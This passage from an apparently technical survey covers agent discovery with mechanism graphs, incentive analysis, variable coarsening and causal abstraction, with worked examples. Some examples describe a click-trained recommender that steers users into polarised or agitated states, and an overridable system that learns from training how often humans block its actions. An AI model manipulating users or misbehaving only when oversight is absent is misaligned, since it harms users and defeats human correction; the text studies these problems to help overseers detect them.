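The agent has to know about these changes, so the experimenter makes them by altering mechanisms. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy passes both tests. It passes the first because U has no downstream effects to cut off, and the second because a mouse whose position didn't depend on its choice would have no reason to change its policy. The arrow from the slip probability to the policy fails the first test, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if it were equally likely to be fed wherever it ended up.

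The second algorithm turns the result into a game graph, a causal influence diagram that may contain several agents. A node is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance node otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, this recovers the original diagram, with X as a chance node.

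The third algorithm goes the other way, from a game graph to a mechanism graph. For each decision D and each other node V, it checks whether the rule behind V could matter when the agent chooses its policy for D. To do this, it gives V an extra parent representing V's mechanism and tests whether that parent is d-connected to the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and the agent's observations. If it is, the algorithm draws an arrow from V's mechanism to the policy for D. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path leads from D to V without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

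### What the proofs assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the true game graph under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, however the experimenter changes the mechanisms.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
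- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Under weaker conditions, the method can still find a real decision, as long as the model includes something the agent cares about and the experimenter can change it in a way that shifts the agent's policy. But the method may then also label some nodes as decisions when they aren't.

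The assumption about connected groups excludes some important cases. If a robot and a human share a utility, as in the "assistance games" that some researchers propose as a model for safe AI, the method assigns all the decisions to one agent. If Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff while Bob's choice affects Ann's payoff, the method mislabels Ann's decision and utility as chance nodes, although she might pick her policy because of how Bob will react to it.

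Optimality is another strong assumption, since training rarely produces a perfect policy. A related result suggests that moderate departures from optimality may not ruin the experiment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the experimenter already knows the variables, the utility and which node is the decision, and uses the decision's responses to interventions to infer the causal structure of the environment. On randomly generated diagrams with a choice between two options, the procedure found the correct structure about 90 per cent of the time, even when agents could lose up to 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the options. This is encouraging for the method of Kenton and colleagues, but doesn't establish that it is equally robust, because their method also has to discover the agent.

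The experimenter also has to make sure that agents know about changes to mechanisms. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cases where some agents know about a change and others don't. In its example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm decides whether to hire. The firm sees the worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy. The worker's best policy depends on the firm's hiring rule, so there is an arrow from the firm's policy to the worker's. But if an experimenter changes the hiring rule without the worker knowing, the worker's policy will not respond, and the experimenter will miss the arrow.

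Mishra and colleagues also count adding or removing a variable as an intervention. Removing a variable from the game removes its effects on other variables, whereas omitting its node from a diagram does not.

### Which system does the adapting

A thermostat does not notice if someone converts the heater into a cooler, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, however, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A policy that developers have frozen after training is generally not an agent, while the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. (Systems that adapt to new information while in use complicate this.)

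Later work also emphasizes adaptation but draws the boundary of agency differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes agency a matter of degree. It excludes the thermostat but counts some robotic grippers as adaptive because they adjust when part of the gripper becomes less responsive. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls it robustly capable if it produces an optimal policy after every change in the environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that deciding whether a system adapts first requires agreeing on which changes in behavior count.

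If a recommender's deployed policy is frozen, a decision node that responds to changed incentives represents the choice made during training.

### One recommender diagram with two readings

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks so that no arrow would run from influenced opinions to utility, and they judged the design safe in this respect. Kenton and colleagues point out that its safety depends on how the developers obtained the predictions. Developers usually train a predictor on past users' clicks, which already reflect any effect that posts had on those users' opinions.

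In the first version of the small recommender with invented click rates, political posts polarise people, and users who started out moderate click on political posts 60 per cent of the time. A predictor trained on logs of those clicks gives political posts a score of 0.6 for a moderate user and apolitical posts 0.4, so the system shows political posts. If users had stayed moderate, they would have clicked on political posts 30 per cent of the time, and the system would have chosen apolitical posts. The policy therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions, even though the diagram has no arrow from influenced opinions to utility.

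The mechanism graph shows this dependence. An arrow runs from the mechanism of influenced opinions (how people change in response to posts) to the mechanism of utility (how predicted clicks depend on the user model and the posts), and another runs from the mechanism of utility to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the system influencing users in a goal-directed way.

Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different design, in which the predictor estimates what the user would click on if their opinions had not changed. It would give political posts a score of 0.3 for a moderate user whether or not such posts polarise people, so the arrow between the two mechanisms would disappear. The ordinary diagram is the same for both designs.

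The graphical test's result is formally correct, because once the predictor is trained, changing a current user's opinion does not change the clicks predicted for that user. But a company that wants to avoid manipulation needs to know whether the system favors posts because of their effect on opinions, and the diagram is falsely reassuring about this when the predictor was trained on ordinary logs.

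Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only when decision mechanisms are the only mechanisms with incoming arrows. Their theorems about converting between game graphs and mechanism graphs include a similar condition. Under the five assumptions, converting a game graph to a mechanism graph and back always returns the original. Converting a mechanism graph to a game graph and back is guaranteed to return the original only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal arrow, which only decision mechanisms can have. The recommender trained on logs breaks this condition because the mechanism of its utility has an incoming arrow but is not a decision mechanism. Converting its mechanism graph to a game graph discards that arrow.

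They think the condition is often reasonable, because causal modelers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. It is harder to accept when a system's reward comes from another trained model. If developers fit a reward model to human ratings, a change in how people rate will change the reward model, so the utility's mechanism has an incoming arrow. An analyst of such a system has to find out what data the developers used before relying on the absence of a path.

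### A policy drawn as an ordinary variable

Mechanism graphs also helped correct a diagram that Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt published in 2021. They studied a system whose actions a human can override before they take effect. In their diagram, an information arrow ran from the human's modification of the action to the decision node for the system's policy, as if the system knew before acting what the human would do.

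Kenton and colleagues separate the policy from the individual decisions. In their diagram, each decision node receives information only about the current state. The resulting action, which the human may have overridden, is a chance node downstream of the decision. An arrow runs from the action's mechanism, which includes how the human tends to override, to the decision's mechanism. A system can therefore learn during training that humans often block a certain action, and choose its policy accordingly, but it can't tell whether they will block it this time. The original diagram would mislead someone who wants to know whether a system could misbehave only when no override is coming.

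### Where the variables come from

The algorithms find arrows and labels for a list of variables, but someone has to supply the list. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and they accept that the labels depend on it. If the modeler leaves out a utility, its parents will look like utilities, and if the modeler leaves out a decision, its children will look like decisions. (They illustrate this with the design of a thermometer.)

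The modeler also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this choice is arbitrary. In their example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves. They draw the cheese's location, the mouse's movement and the result as three ordinary variables, but one can draw the same causal structure with some of the variables labeled as mechanisms. The discovery algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms. If a situation repeats, it is natural to treat whatever stays the same across rounds as a mechanism, but there is no such guide for a one-off situation.

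MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of goal-directedness that needs no mechanism variables. The analyst picks a possible decision and a possible utility, and predicts how an agent with that utility would act at every level of competence, from random to optimal. The score is how much better the best of these predictions fits the actual behavior than a random guess does. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Unlike the method of Kenton and colleagues, this gives degrees of goal-directedness.

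The score still depends on the choice of variables. Given a broad enough class of utilities, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If an analyst omits the variable that a system is really pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. The score can also depend on whether a variable has two values or many. And because the score reflects behavior under one set of conditions, it may not distinguish a goal from something that merely goes along with that goal in those conditions. Interventions separate the two better.

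A harder problem arises when none of the most obvious variables represents the agent. Critics of the discovery method give the example of a game world such as Minecraft, modeled as a lattice with a variable for what occupies each location. No single variable represents the player, because the player moves around. The player's choices affect the locations it visits, and those choices would change if the rules of the game changed. The contents of many locations would therefore respond to changes in the rules, and the algorithm might label nearly all of them as decisions.

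To avoid this, the modeler needs variables that combine information from many locations, such as the player's position or its next move. But these variables must also satisfy the rule about interventions. An experimenter can change the player's position only by changing the contents of several locations together, and different ways of doing that might have different effects, as with total cholesterol.

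*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses part of this problem with an algorithm that labels observations as belonging to an object, its boundary or its environment. The labels can change over time, so the object can move. In data about a flame, for example, the labels distinguish the flame from its surroundings. But the algorithm may find objects that aren't what a modeler wants. When a single point moved chaotically between two regions, the algorithm labeled it as the object in one region and as the environment in the other. These labels reasonably describe a change of phase, but not a decision-maker. An analyst would still have to test whether an object the algorithm finds adapts its behavior.

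Even with a good list of variables, the number of experiments grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with two values each form 90 ordered pairs, and for each pair there are 256 ways to set the other eight. MacDermott and colleagues describe the discovery algorithm as theoretical for now. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist under extra assumptions and that experiments can take few resources in software simulations. They also recommend the procedure as a thought experiment, which is how they use it on the recommender. An analyst who can't run interventions can still ask what would happen to the policy if users responded to posts differently.

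### Testing whether to merge agents

Experiments can also help an analyst choose between lists of variables that people have already proposed. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, investigate when a modeler can treat a group of agents as a single agent. Roughly, they intervene on the detailed model and check whether a coarser model correctly predicts the result. (They use this to justify a one-agent diagram of a system that consists of an actor and a critic.)

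In one simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility depends on their own country's pollution and on the world total. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all the citizens. They then tried to predict the pollution levels with a model whose only agents were the five countries. They compared this model with a baseline that always predicted the outcome under the original preferences.

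| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, chosen by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Merging the citizens into one decision node per country therefore works well under two of the voting rules. Under the random dictator rule, it predicts worse than assuming nothing has changed, although a different form of utility function for the countries might have predicted better.

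This approach needs a safeguard, because any variable counts as an agent if it is assigned the same utility for every outcome, which makes all its policies optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that a node in the coarse model cannot be a non-trivial agent if the detailed mechanisms behind it do not respond to any other mechanism and the coarse model preserves every distinction among the node's inputs.

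A thermostat shows why the condition on inputs matters. Suppose it turns on the heating below 15 degrees, but a modeler records the temperature only as "below 20" or "20 or above". In a mild month, many readings below 20 are above 15, so the heating is often off when the recorded value is "below 20". In a harsh month, nearly all of them are below 15, so the heating is nearly always on. The thermostat follows the same rule in both months, but in the coarse model it appears to adapt to the climate.

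## Keeping only the distinctions that matter to the decision

If the thermostat had turned the heating on below 20 degrees instead of below 15, the modeler's two temperature values would have been enough. Decision analysts have a general rule that two states of the world can share a value when the difference between them doesn't affect what one should do. This rule resembles proportionality, but it keeps the differences that matter to a choice instead of those that matter to an effect.

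### Is the variable clear?

An analyst must know what a distinction is before judging whether it matters. Ronald Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, recommends a clarity test for this. The analyst imagines a clairvoyant who knows every past, present and future fact but makes no judgments. A variable passes if the clairvoyant could give its value without asking what the analyst meant.

*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) applies the test to a diagram about smoking and diet. The node "cardiovascular status" fails because it could mean average blood pressure over a week or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain, and it could refer to next year or the year after. The node passes if it is defined as the average diameter of the patient's major coronary arteries, measured by angiography one year from now.

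Variables about software users are often harder to define precisely. *Clarity Test*, a teaching slide on a Stanford website, lists the price of gasoline in cents per gallon alongside whether a user needs help with Excel charts and whether the user's personality is dominant or submissive. The clairvoyant could report the price but would have to ask what counts as needing help. "The user is better off" also fails the test until someone specifies which facts would make it true.

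A variable should pass the test, but passing isn't enough. Total cholesterol passes easily, even though setting it to a given level has no single effect on heart disease. A variable can also be clear but not worth including.

### What a finer model is worth

Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, show how to estimate whether refining a model is worth the effort before doing it. They consider three kinds of refinement: improving the model's probabilities and utilities, defining its states and options more finely, and adding variables that affect the existing ones.

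Refining a model may change the expected utility that it assigns to each option. Call the refined figure for option k μₖ. The analyst doesn't know μₖ yet, but can give a probability distribution for it. The expected value of refinement is then

E[maxₖ μₖ] − maxₖ E[μₖ].

The first term is the average result of refining the model and then choosing the best option. The second is the result of choosing now. The difference is positive only if the refinement might change the choice.

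In their example, a host is deciding whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors, and wonders whether to split "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle". These are the host's provisional utilities:

| Location | Downpour (probability 0.2) | Drizzle (0.2) | Sunshine (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Indoors | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The host thinks further reflection could raise or lower each rain utility except the zero by up to 0.05. The two locations are so close that this could reverse the choice, but the expected gain is only about 0.0008. (The paper prints 0.3008, which must be an error, since neither location can be worth more than 0.63.) In a simpler version with a single state for rain, the host knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5. Learning the exact chance is worth about 0.02, more than 25 times as much as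 splitting the rain state.

The analyst then deducts an amount for the extra work and computation, which gives the refinement's net value. Poh and Horvitz suggest making whichever refinement has the highest net value, recalculating, and stopping when none has a positive net value. This procedure can stop too early if two refinements are useful only together, so they also suggest looking two steps ahead. Their later paper, *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, shows that an analyst can sometimes use the graph alone to rank variables by the value of learning them. If X screens off Y from the utility, and neither is downstream of the decision, learning X is worth at least as much as learning Y, so an analyst choosing which new variable to model can start with X.

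The method's main weakness is that it needs probabilities for what a refinement would reveal. Poh and Horvitz suspect that experienced analysts have a good sense of these, and suggest that automated systems could collect statistics on past refinements. But there may be little experience to draw on for a new kind of AI system.

### Grouping values by their effects

Causal feature learning works in the other direction. It starts with very detailed data, such as the pixels of an image, and finds out which differences one can discard. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, put two images in the same group if showing either one would give a certain behavior the same probability:

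P(behavior | set image to i) = P(behavior | set image to j).

The word "set" matters because a feature can predict the behavior without causing it. In their example, a hidden coin toss adds a vertical bar to the image and also makes the behavior more likely, but not through the bar. A second coin toss adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behavior more likely. Both bars predict the behavior equally well, but drawing a vertical bar onto an image would not affect the behavior. The method therefore groups images only by whether they contain a horizontal bar.

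Testing every possible image would take too many experiments. Chalupka and colleagues prove that images that predict the behavior equally well in observational data also have the same effect on it, apart from a set of exceptions with measure zero. Researchers can therefore group images by prediction first, run one experiment per group, and merge the groups that have the same effect. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables divided into intervals.

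*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) groups effects as well as causes. Two effects belong together if, under every intervention on the cause, one is as likely as the other. The test case was a simulation of 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. In some of the neurons, horizontal bars tended to produce a pulse and vertical bars a 30 Hz rhythm. The other neurons synchronized half the time for reasons unrelated to the images. Ordinary clustering of the recordings would have split the groups according to this synchrony, but the paper's algorithm recovered the four groups defined by the presence or absence of the pulse and the 30 Hz rhythm.

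In the cholesterol example, the method would merge the two mixtures that make up a medium total only in the version where both carry the same risk of heart disease. This grouping guarantees that every way of setting the coarse variable to a given value has the same effect on the outcome the analyst chose, though not necessarily on other outcomes.

### Grouping values by expected utility

In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) object that causal feature learning keeps trivial distinctions and discards important ones. Their pragmatic version groups states that have the same value to an agent, instead of states that have the same effect.

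| Method | Two values of the cause share a group if | Two values of the effect share a group if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | Setting either one gives every effect the same probability | They are equally likely under every setting of the cause |
| Pragmatic version | Both give the highest available expected utility, or neither does | The agent values them equally under every setting of the cause |

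The two methods give different results for a person deciding whether to smoke. Kinney and Watson use invented probabilities for the age at death, and the last column follows from the utilities they supply.

| Choice | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1772 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1729 |
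| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1947 |

Causal feature learning keeps the two kinds of cigarette apart because they lead to slightly different outcome probabilities. It merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or over because these are equally likely whatever the person smokes. The pragmatic version instead merges the cigarettes, because neither is the best choice, and separates the deaths, because the person values the early one at about −1000 and the late one at more than 2000.

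The pragmatic rule for causes puts every choice except the best into one group, however bad some of them are. This grouping works only while the best choice remains available. If someone is certain to smoke, Marlboro becomes the best choice and no longer belongs in a group with the other kind of cigarette. Likewise, if engineers blocked an AI system's highest-scoring action, the analyst would need to distinguish among the remaining actions, which the model had grouped together.

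Kinney and Watson ran both methods on 10,000 samples from a simulated system in which the cause and the effect each took the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and each method found the groups its definition implied. Causal feature learning merged the cause values −1 and 1 and the effect values −2 and 2. The pragmatic algorithm, which at this stage merges causes with equal expected utility, instead merged the cause values −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of 2.25. It kept −1 and 1 apart because their expected utilities were 4.5 and 7.5.

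They also reanalyzed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature data from the equatorial Pacific. Causal feature learning found four wind patterns, including ones associated with El Niño and La Niña. For the pragmatic version, they invented an agent that strongly prefers temperatures near 26°C. Although they set the algorithm to find four groups, only one distinct wind pattern emerged, an extreme form of the one that causes El Niño. They conclude that this agent has reason to distinguish that pattern from the others but little reason to distinguish among the rest.

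One might object that such an algorithm discovers nothing about the weather and only returns the interests someone fed into it. Kinney and Watson reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. This defense is reasonable when the person using the model is also the one whose goals shaped it.

### Smaller models of longer tasks

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, July 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks with many steps. In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly sees the current state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The number of states grows quickly. An electric taxi that carries a passenger across a 3 × 3 grid has 93 states when the state includes its battery level and whether the passenger is on board. On a 100 × 100 grid, it has about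 ten million.

The analyst first picks a property, such as keeping the chance of an empty battery as low as possible. The method then groups the states in three steps:

- It calculates the best achievable probability for every state and picks out a set of states, for example those that are nearly safe.
- It finds the smallest combinations of conditions that guarantee membership in that set. One such combination for the taxi is that the battery is not empty and the taxi is in the corner with the charging station.
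- It groups states that satisfy exactly the same combinations.

A more elaborate version repeats this for successive slices of the state space. A cruder one only drops variables that never matter.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks: grid worlds, network and communication protocols, and a resource scheduler. The simplest version kept fewer than 20 per cent of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The repeated version kept more states but produced the best policies of the three versions, although Schmidt and colleagues count its policies as good on only 5 of the 14. The cruder version removed nothing in 38 per cent of cases.

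Results also depended on the method for combining the behavior of merged states. Simple averaging gave nearly perfect policies in almost half of the experiments and reasonable ones in about 35 of 44, but it can be arbitrarily wrong. A more cautious method treats the choice among the merged states as an opponent's move. It gives a range guaranteed to contain the true value, and it performed best overall. Reusing groupings from small models on larger ones kept some policies close to optimal but made others as bad as possible.

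These reductions are large, but the method has to solve the full model first, and some of the calculations did not finish in 12 hours. Grouping states for a single purpose also discards information that other purposes may need. In the taxi example, the smaller model leaves out whether the passenger is on board because that makes no difference to battery safety, so the model can't be used to find out whether the taxi leaves people stranded.

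### When the system and its overseer want different things

A decision analyst normally works for the person making the decision, so that person's utility function determines which distinctions to keep. In an incentive analysis, the decision node belongs to an AI system, and the system's overseer reads the diagram. The overseer may care a great deal about a distinction that is irrelevant to the system's decision.

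Suppose a recommender can show a calm feed or a heated one and is rewarded for clicks. By the end of the evening, the user is in one of four states. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| State of the user | Click rate | Well-being out of 10 | Probability with the calm feed | Probability with the heated feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed in football | 0.6 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Absorbed in cookery | 0.6 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
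| Agitated | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Content and logged off | 0 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The expected click rate is 0.48 with the calm feed and 0.54 with the heated one, so the system shows the heated feed. Average well-being then falls from 7.4 to 3.2.

If an analyst groups the user's states by the system's utility, the first three become a single value, "engaged". The model still correctly predicts the click rate for both feeds and which one the system chooses. It also correctly shows that the system gains by making users engaged, which an overseer might find reassuring.

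Adding well-being to this model makes the problem worse. Under the calm feed, engaged users average 7.25 in well-being. If the overseer uses that figure for all engaged users, the model predicts that the heated feed will lower average well-being only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.3. "Engaged" has the same fault as total cholesterol, because its effect on well-being depends on how the user came to be engaged, and the system picks the way that gets more clicks.

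Grouping states by the overseer's utility alone doesn't work either. This would merge the two absorbed states with "content and logged off", because well-being is 8 in all three. The overseer could see who was doing well, but the model would not show the system's reason to keep contented people from logging off.

The remedy is to merge two user states, s and t, only if they are equal by both standards. If S is the system's utility, V is the overseer's and d is the decision, the condition is

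S(d, s) = S(d, t) and V(d, s) = V(d, t) for every d.

In the example, the two absorbed states merge and the other two stay separate, which leaves three values. These three values give the correct expected clicks and well-being for every policy. In general, if the system's utility gives m groups and the overseer's gives n, the combined grouping has at most m × n groups.

The diagram then has an arrow from posts to the user's state, and arrows from that state to clicks and well-being. Clicks are the system's only utility node. Since no path leads from well-being to clicks, the system has no instrumental control incentive on well-being, and the damage is a side effect of its incentive to control the user's state. The diagram now shows this damage, which the overseer would miss by looking only at what the system has an incentive to control.

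Poh and Horvitz's formula shows how much more splitting the value "engaged" in two is worth to the overseer than by the system's reward. Suppose the overseer scores a feed as its well-being plus ten times its click rate, and has to decide whether to allow the heated one. With the "engaged" model, the heated feed scores 12.7 and the calm feed 12.2, so the overseer allows it. Separating agitated users from absorbed ones shows that the heated feed's true score is 8.6, so forbidding it gains 3.6 points. Even if the overseer had put the chance of this discovery at only one in ten, and expected no change otherwise, the split would have been worth 0.36 points in advance. By the system's reward, the split is worth nothing, so an automated modeler that used the reward to decide where to add detail would never make it.

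Real states rarely match exactly on either measure, so the analyst needs a tolerance. A sensible one limits how much well-being can vary within a group. If the states in each group differ by at most half a point, and the analyst gives the group a figure within that range, the predicted average for any policy is wrong by at most half a point. This holds however hard the system optimizes, as long as the model has the right probabilities for the groups. The "engaged" group spans six points, so a figure within its range could be wrong by up to six points.

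Grouping by both utilities still requires the overseer to say what matters, in terms that would pass the clarity test. Users, the company and a regulator may give different answers, and each added utility can only split the groups further, so with enough of them, few values can still be merged. People also discover new concerns after a system is in use. If a regulator later asks about users' political views, an analyst can answer by regrouping the detailed records, but not if they stored only the merged values.

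## Causal abstraction as the test of a coarse model

A smaller model that keeps the right distinctions can still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly. Causal abstraction theory tests for this by comparing the result of intervening on the detailed model and then coarsening the outcome with the result of coarsening the model first and then intervening on it. If the two results always agree, the coarse model faithfully describes the same system.

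Many coarse models of one system can pass the causal abstraction test. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), whose definition most later work builds on, says that no model is "correct" and offers no rule for choosing among those that pass.

### The condition in symbols

The test needs a low-level model, a high-level model and two translations. The map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state, and the map ω turns each low-level intervention into a high-level one. Each model also comes with a list of allowed interventions. Write L(i) for the distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and H(j) for the distribution over high-level states after intervention j. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if

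τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

The left side intervenes and then coarsens, and the right side does the reverse.

Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements for ω. Every allowed high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that someone could carry it out. The map ω must also preserve order, which means that if one can perform a second low-level intervention on top of a first without undoing it, the same must be true of their high-level translations.

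An example shows why order matters. A low-level model has X₁ fixed at 1 and X₂ random, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step adds to the first in the low-level model, but in the high-level model "set the sum to 0" contradicts "set the sum to 1". The distributions match in every case, but someone using the high-level model would wrongly conclude that taking the second step required undoing the first.

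### Ninety-nine voters and two advertisements

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the condition with an election. There are 99 voters, and a campaign can show either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, one for each vote, and one for the total in favor. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and the overall total with a variable for which side won.

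Beckers and Halpern give no numbers, so the probabilities below are invented. Each group's column gives the chance that a member votes in favor. The voters decide independently once they have seen the advertisements.

| Advertisements shown | Older, wealthy voters | Suburban mothers | Young singles | Expected votes in favor | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 46.2 | 0.25 |
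| First only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 49.5 | 0.50 |
| Second only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.8 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 56.1 | 0.91 |

With the first advertisement alone, 99 people vote in the low-level model, and the analyst then adds up each group's votes and records the winner. In the high-level model, the advertisement acts directly on the three group totals, which average 19.8, 16.5 and 13.2. Both routes give the same distribution over the totals and the same 50 per cent chance of winning. They also agree in the other three rows, so the condition holds.

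The abstraction holds because the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. If someone bribed one of the older voters to vote in favor, the group's expected total with no advertisements would rise from 13.2 to 13.8, but the total wouldn't be fixed at any particular number. The high-level model can't represent this bribe, because it only allows setting the total to a number or leaving it alone.

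If we instead fix all 33 votes in the group, there are about 573 million ways to get exactly 20 in favor. They all have the same effect on the result, so they can all translate to "set the group's total to 20". If one of the 33 were a celebrity whose vote swayed the other groups, this translation would fail, because a total of 20 that included her vote would have different consequences from one that didn't. The same ambiguity made total cholesterol a bad variable.

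Whether a coarse model passes depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues note that the transformations in their own examples would stop being exact if more low-level interventions were allowed. A short list suits a campaign that can only buy broadcast advertisements, but an AI system that can message voters one at a time has options that the two advertisement variables don't describe. A modeler could make almost any coarse model pass by leaving out the interventions it fails on, so for an incentive analysis the list should at least include everything the system can do.

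### When one can omit or average

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several common simplifications are exact. A modeler can omit a variable that affects nothing else in the model. In a model without cycles, a modeler can also omit any variable that no allowed intervention targets. Exact transformations can be chained, so a modeler can simplify in stages and check each stage separately.

The second kind of omission works only if the noise terms in the smaller model may depend on one another, but the graphical tests for incentives assume they are independent. Removing the user's original opinions from the recommender diagram can therefore be a good abstraction in this theory, even though it makes the d-separation test misleading.

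Averaging requires stricter conditions. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a linear model in which several causes affect several effects, and replace each set with its average. The averaged model is exact if every cause has the same total effect, and if the allowed interventions set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. Suppose a minute of video adds 1 to a user's stress and 2 to their tiredness, while a minute of text adds 2 and 1. Each minute adds 3 in total, so the average of video and text minutes is enough to predict the average of stress and tiredness. If a minute of text instead added 2 to stress and took 1 away from tiredness, ten minutes of video would raise that average by 15 and ten minutes of text would raise it by 5, but the coarse model would predict the same increase for both.

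Their last result concerns processes that settle into an equilibrium. Under certain conditions, a model of the equilibrium is an exact transformation of the step-by-step model. The equilibrium model can contain cycles even when the step-by-step model has none, and then it can't be drawn as a causal influence diagram.

### Why the definition had to become stricter

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations let through pairs of models that nobody would call two descriptions of one system.

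In Beckers and Halpern's first counterexample, the two models are unrelated. Each has only one setting of its noise, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. One could model a thermostat and the other an election. If τ maps every state of the thermostat to the election's one actual result, the condition holds, and it also holds in the other direction. This counterexample depends on a convenient choice of probabilities, so Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation, which has to work for every probability distribution over the low-level noise.

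*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) starts from probabilities and causal effects instead of structural equations. It imposes the consistency condition independently of the probabilities, so a convenient choice of distribution can't hide a mismatch. It covers both coarsening and inclusions, in which one model is embedded in another.

Uniform transformations still allow too much, because the modeler can choose ω freely. Suppose a light copies a switch in one model, and the two are independent in another. In the first model, the only allowed interventions flip the switch. In the second, the only allowed interventions set the switch and the light to matching positions. The light then always matches the switch in both models, and each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switch controls the light only in the first.

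Another counterexample adds a variable to the high-level model. The variable is always 1 in practice, but setting it to 0 would make all the other variables behave in some arbitrary way. Nothing in the low-level model corresponds to that setting, so the supposedly coarser model contains more detail than the finer one.

The next definition, τ-abstraction, excludes both cases. It requires every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state, which rules out the surplus variable. The modeler also no longer chooses ω, because τ determines it. To translate a low-level intervention, one applies τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation and can't be on the list. For example, fixing all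 33 older votes, with 20 in favor, leaves exactly the high-level states in which that group's total is 20. Fixing just one of them in favor leaves totals from 1 to 33, which matches no high-level intervention.

With particular noise u, the low-level model produces a single state after intervention i, written L(u, i). A map σ translates low-level noise into high-level noise. The condition becomes

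τ(L(u, i)) = H(σ(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed i.

This version needs no probabilities at all.

A τ-abstraction may still allow only a few interventions. In a strong abstraction, every possible high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and the condition must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Two of Beckers and Halpern's examples fail this test for different reasons.

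- A low-level model describes an object's mass, speed and height, and the high-level model describes its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, since speed and height could take any values, so the rule translates it as "do nothing". But doubling the mass of an object at a given speed and height doubles both energies. The high-level model works only if the list excludes interventions on mass alone.
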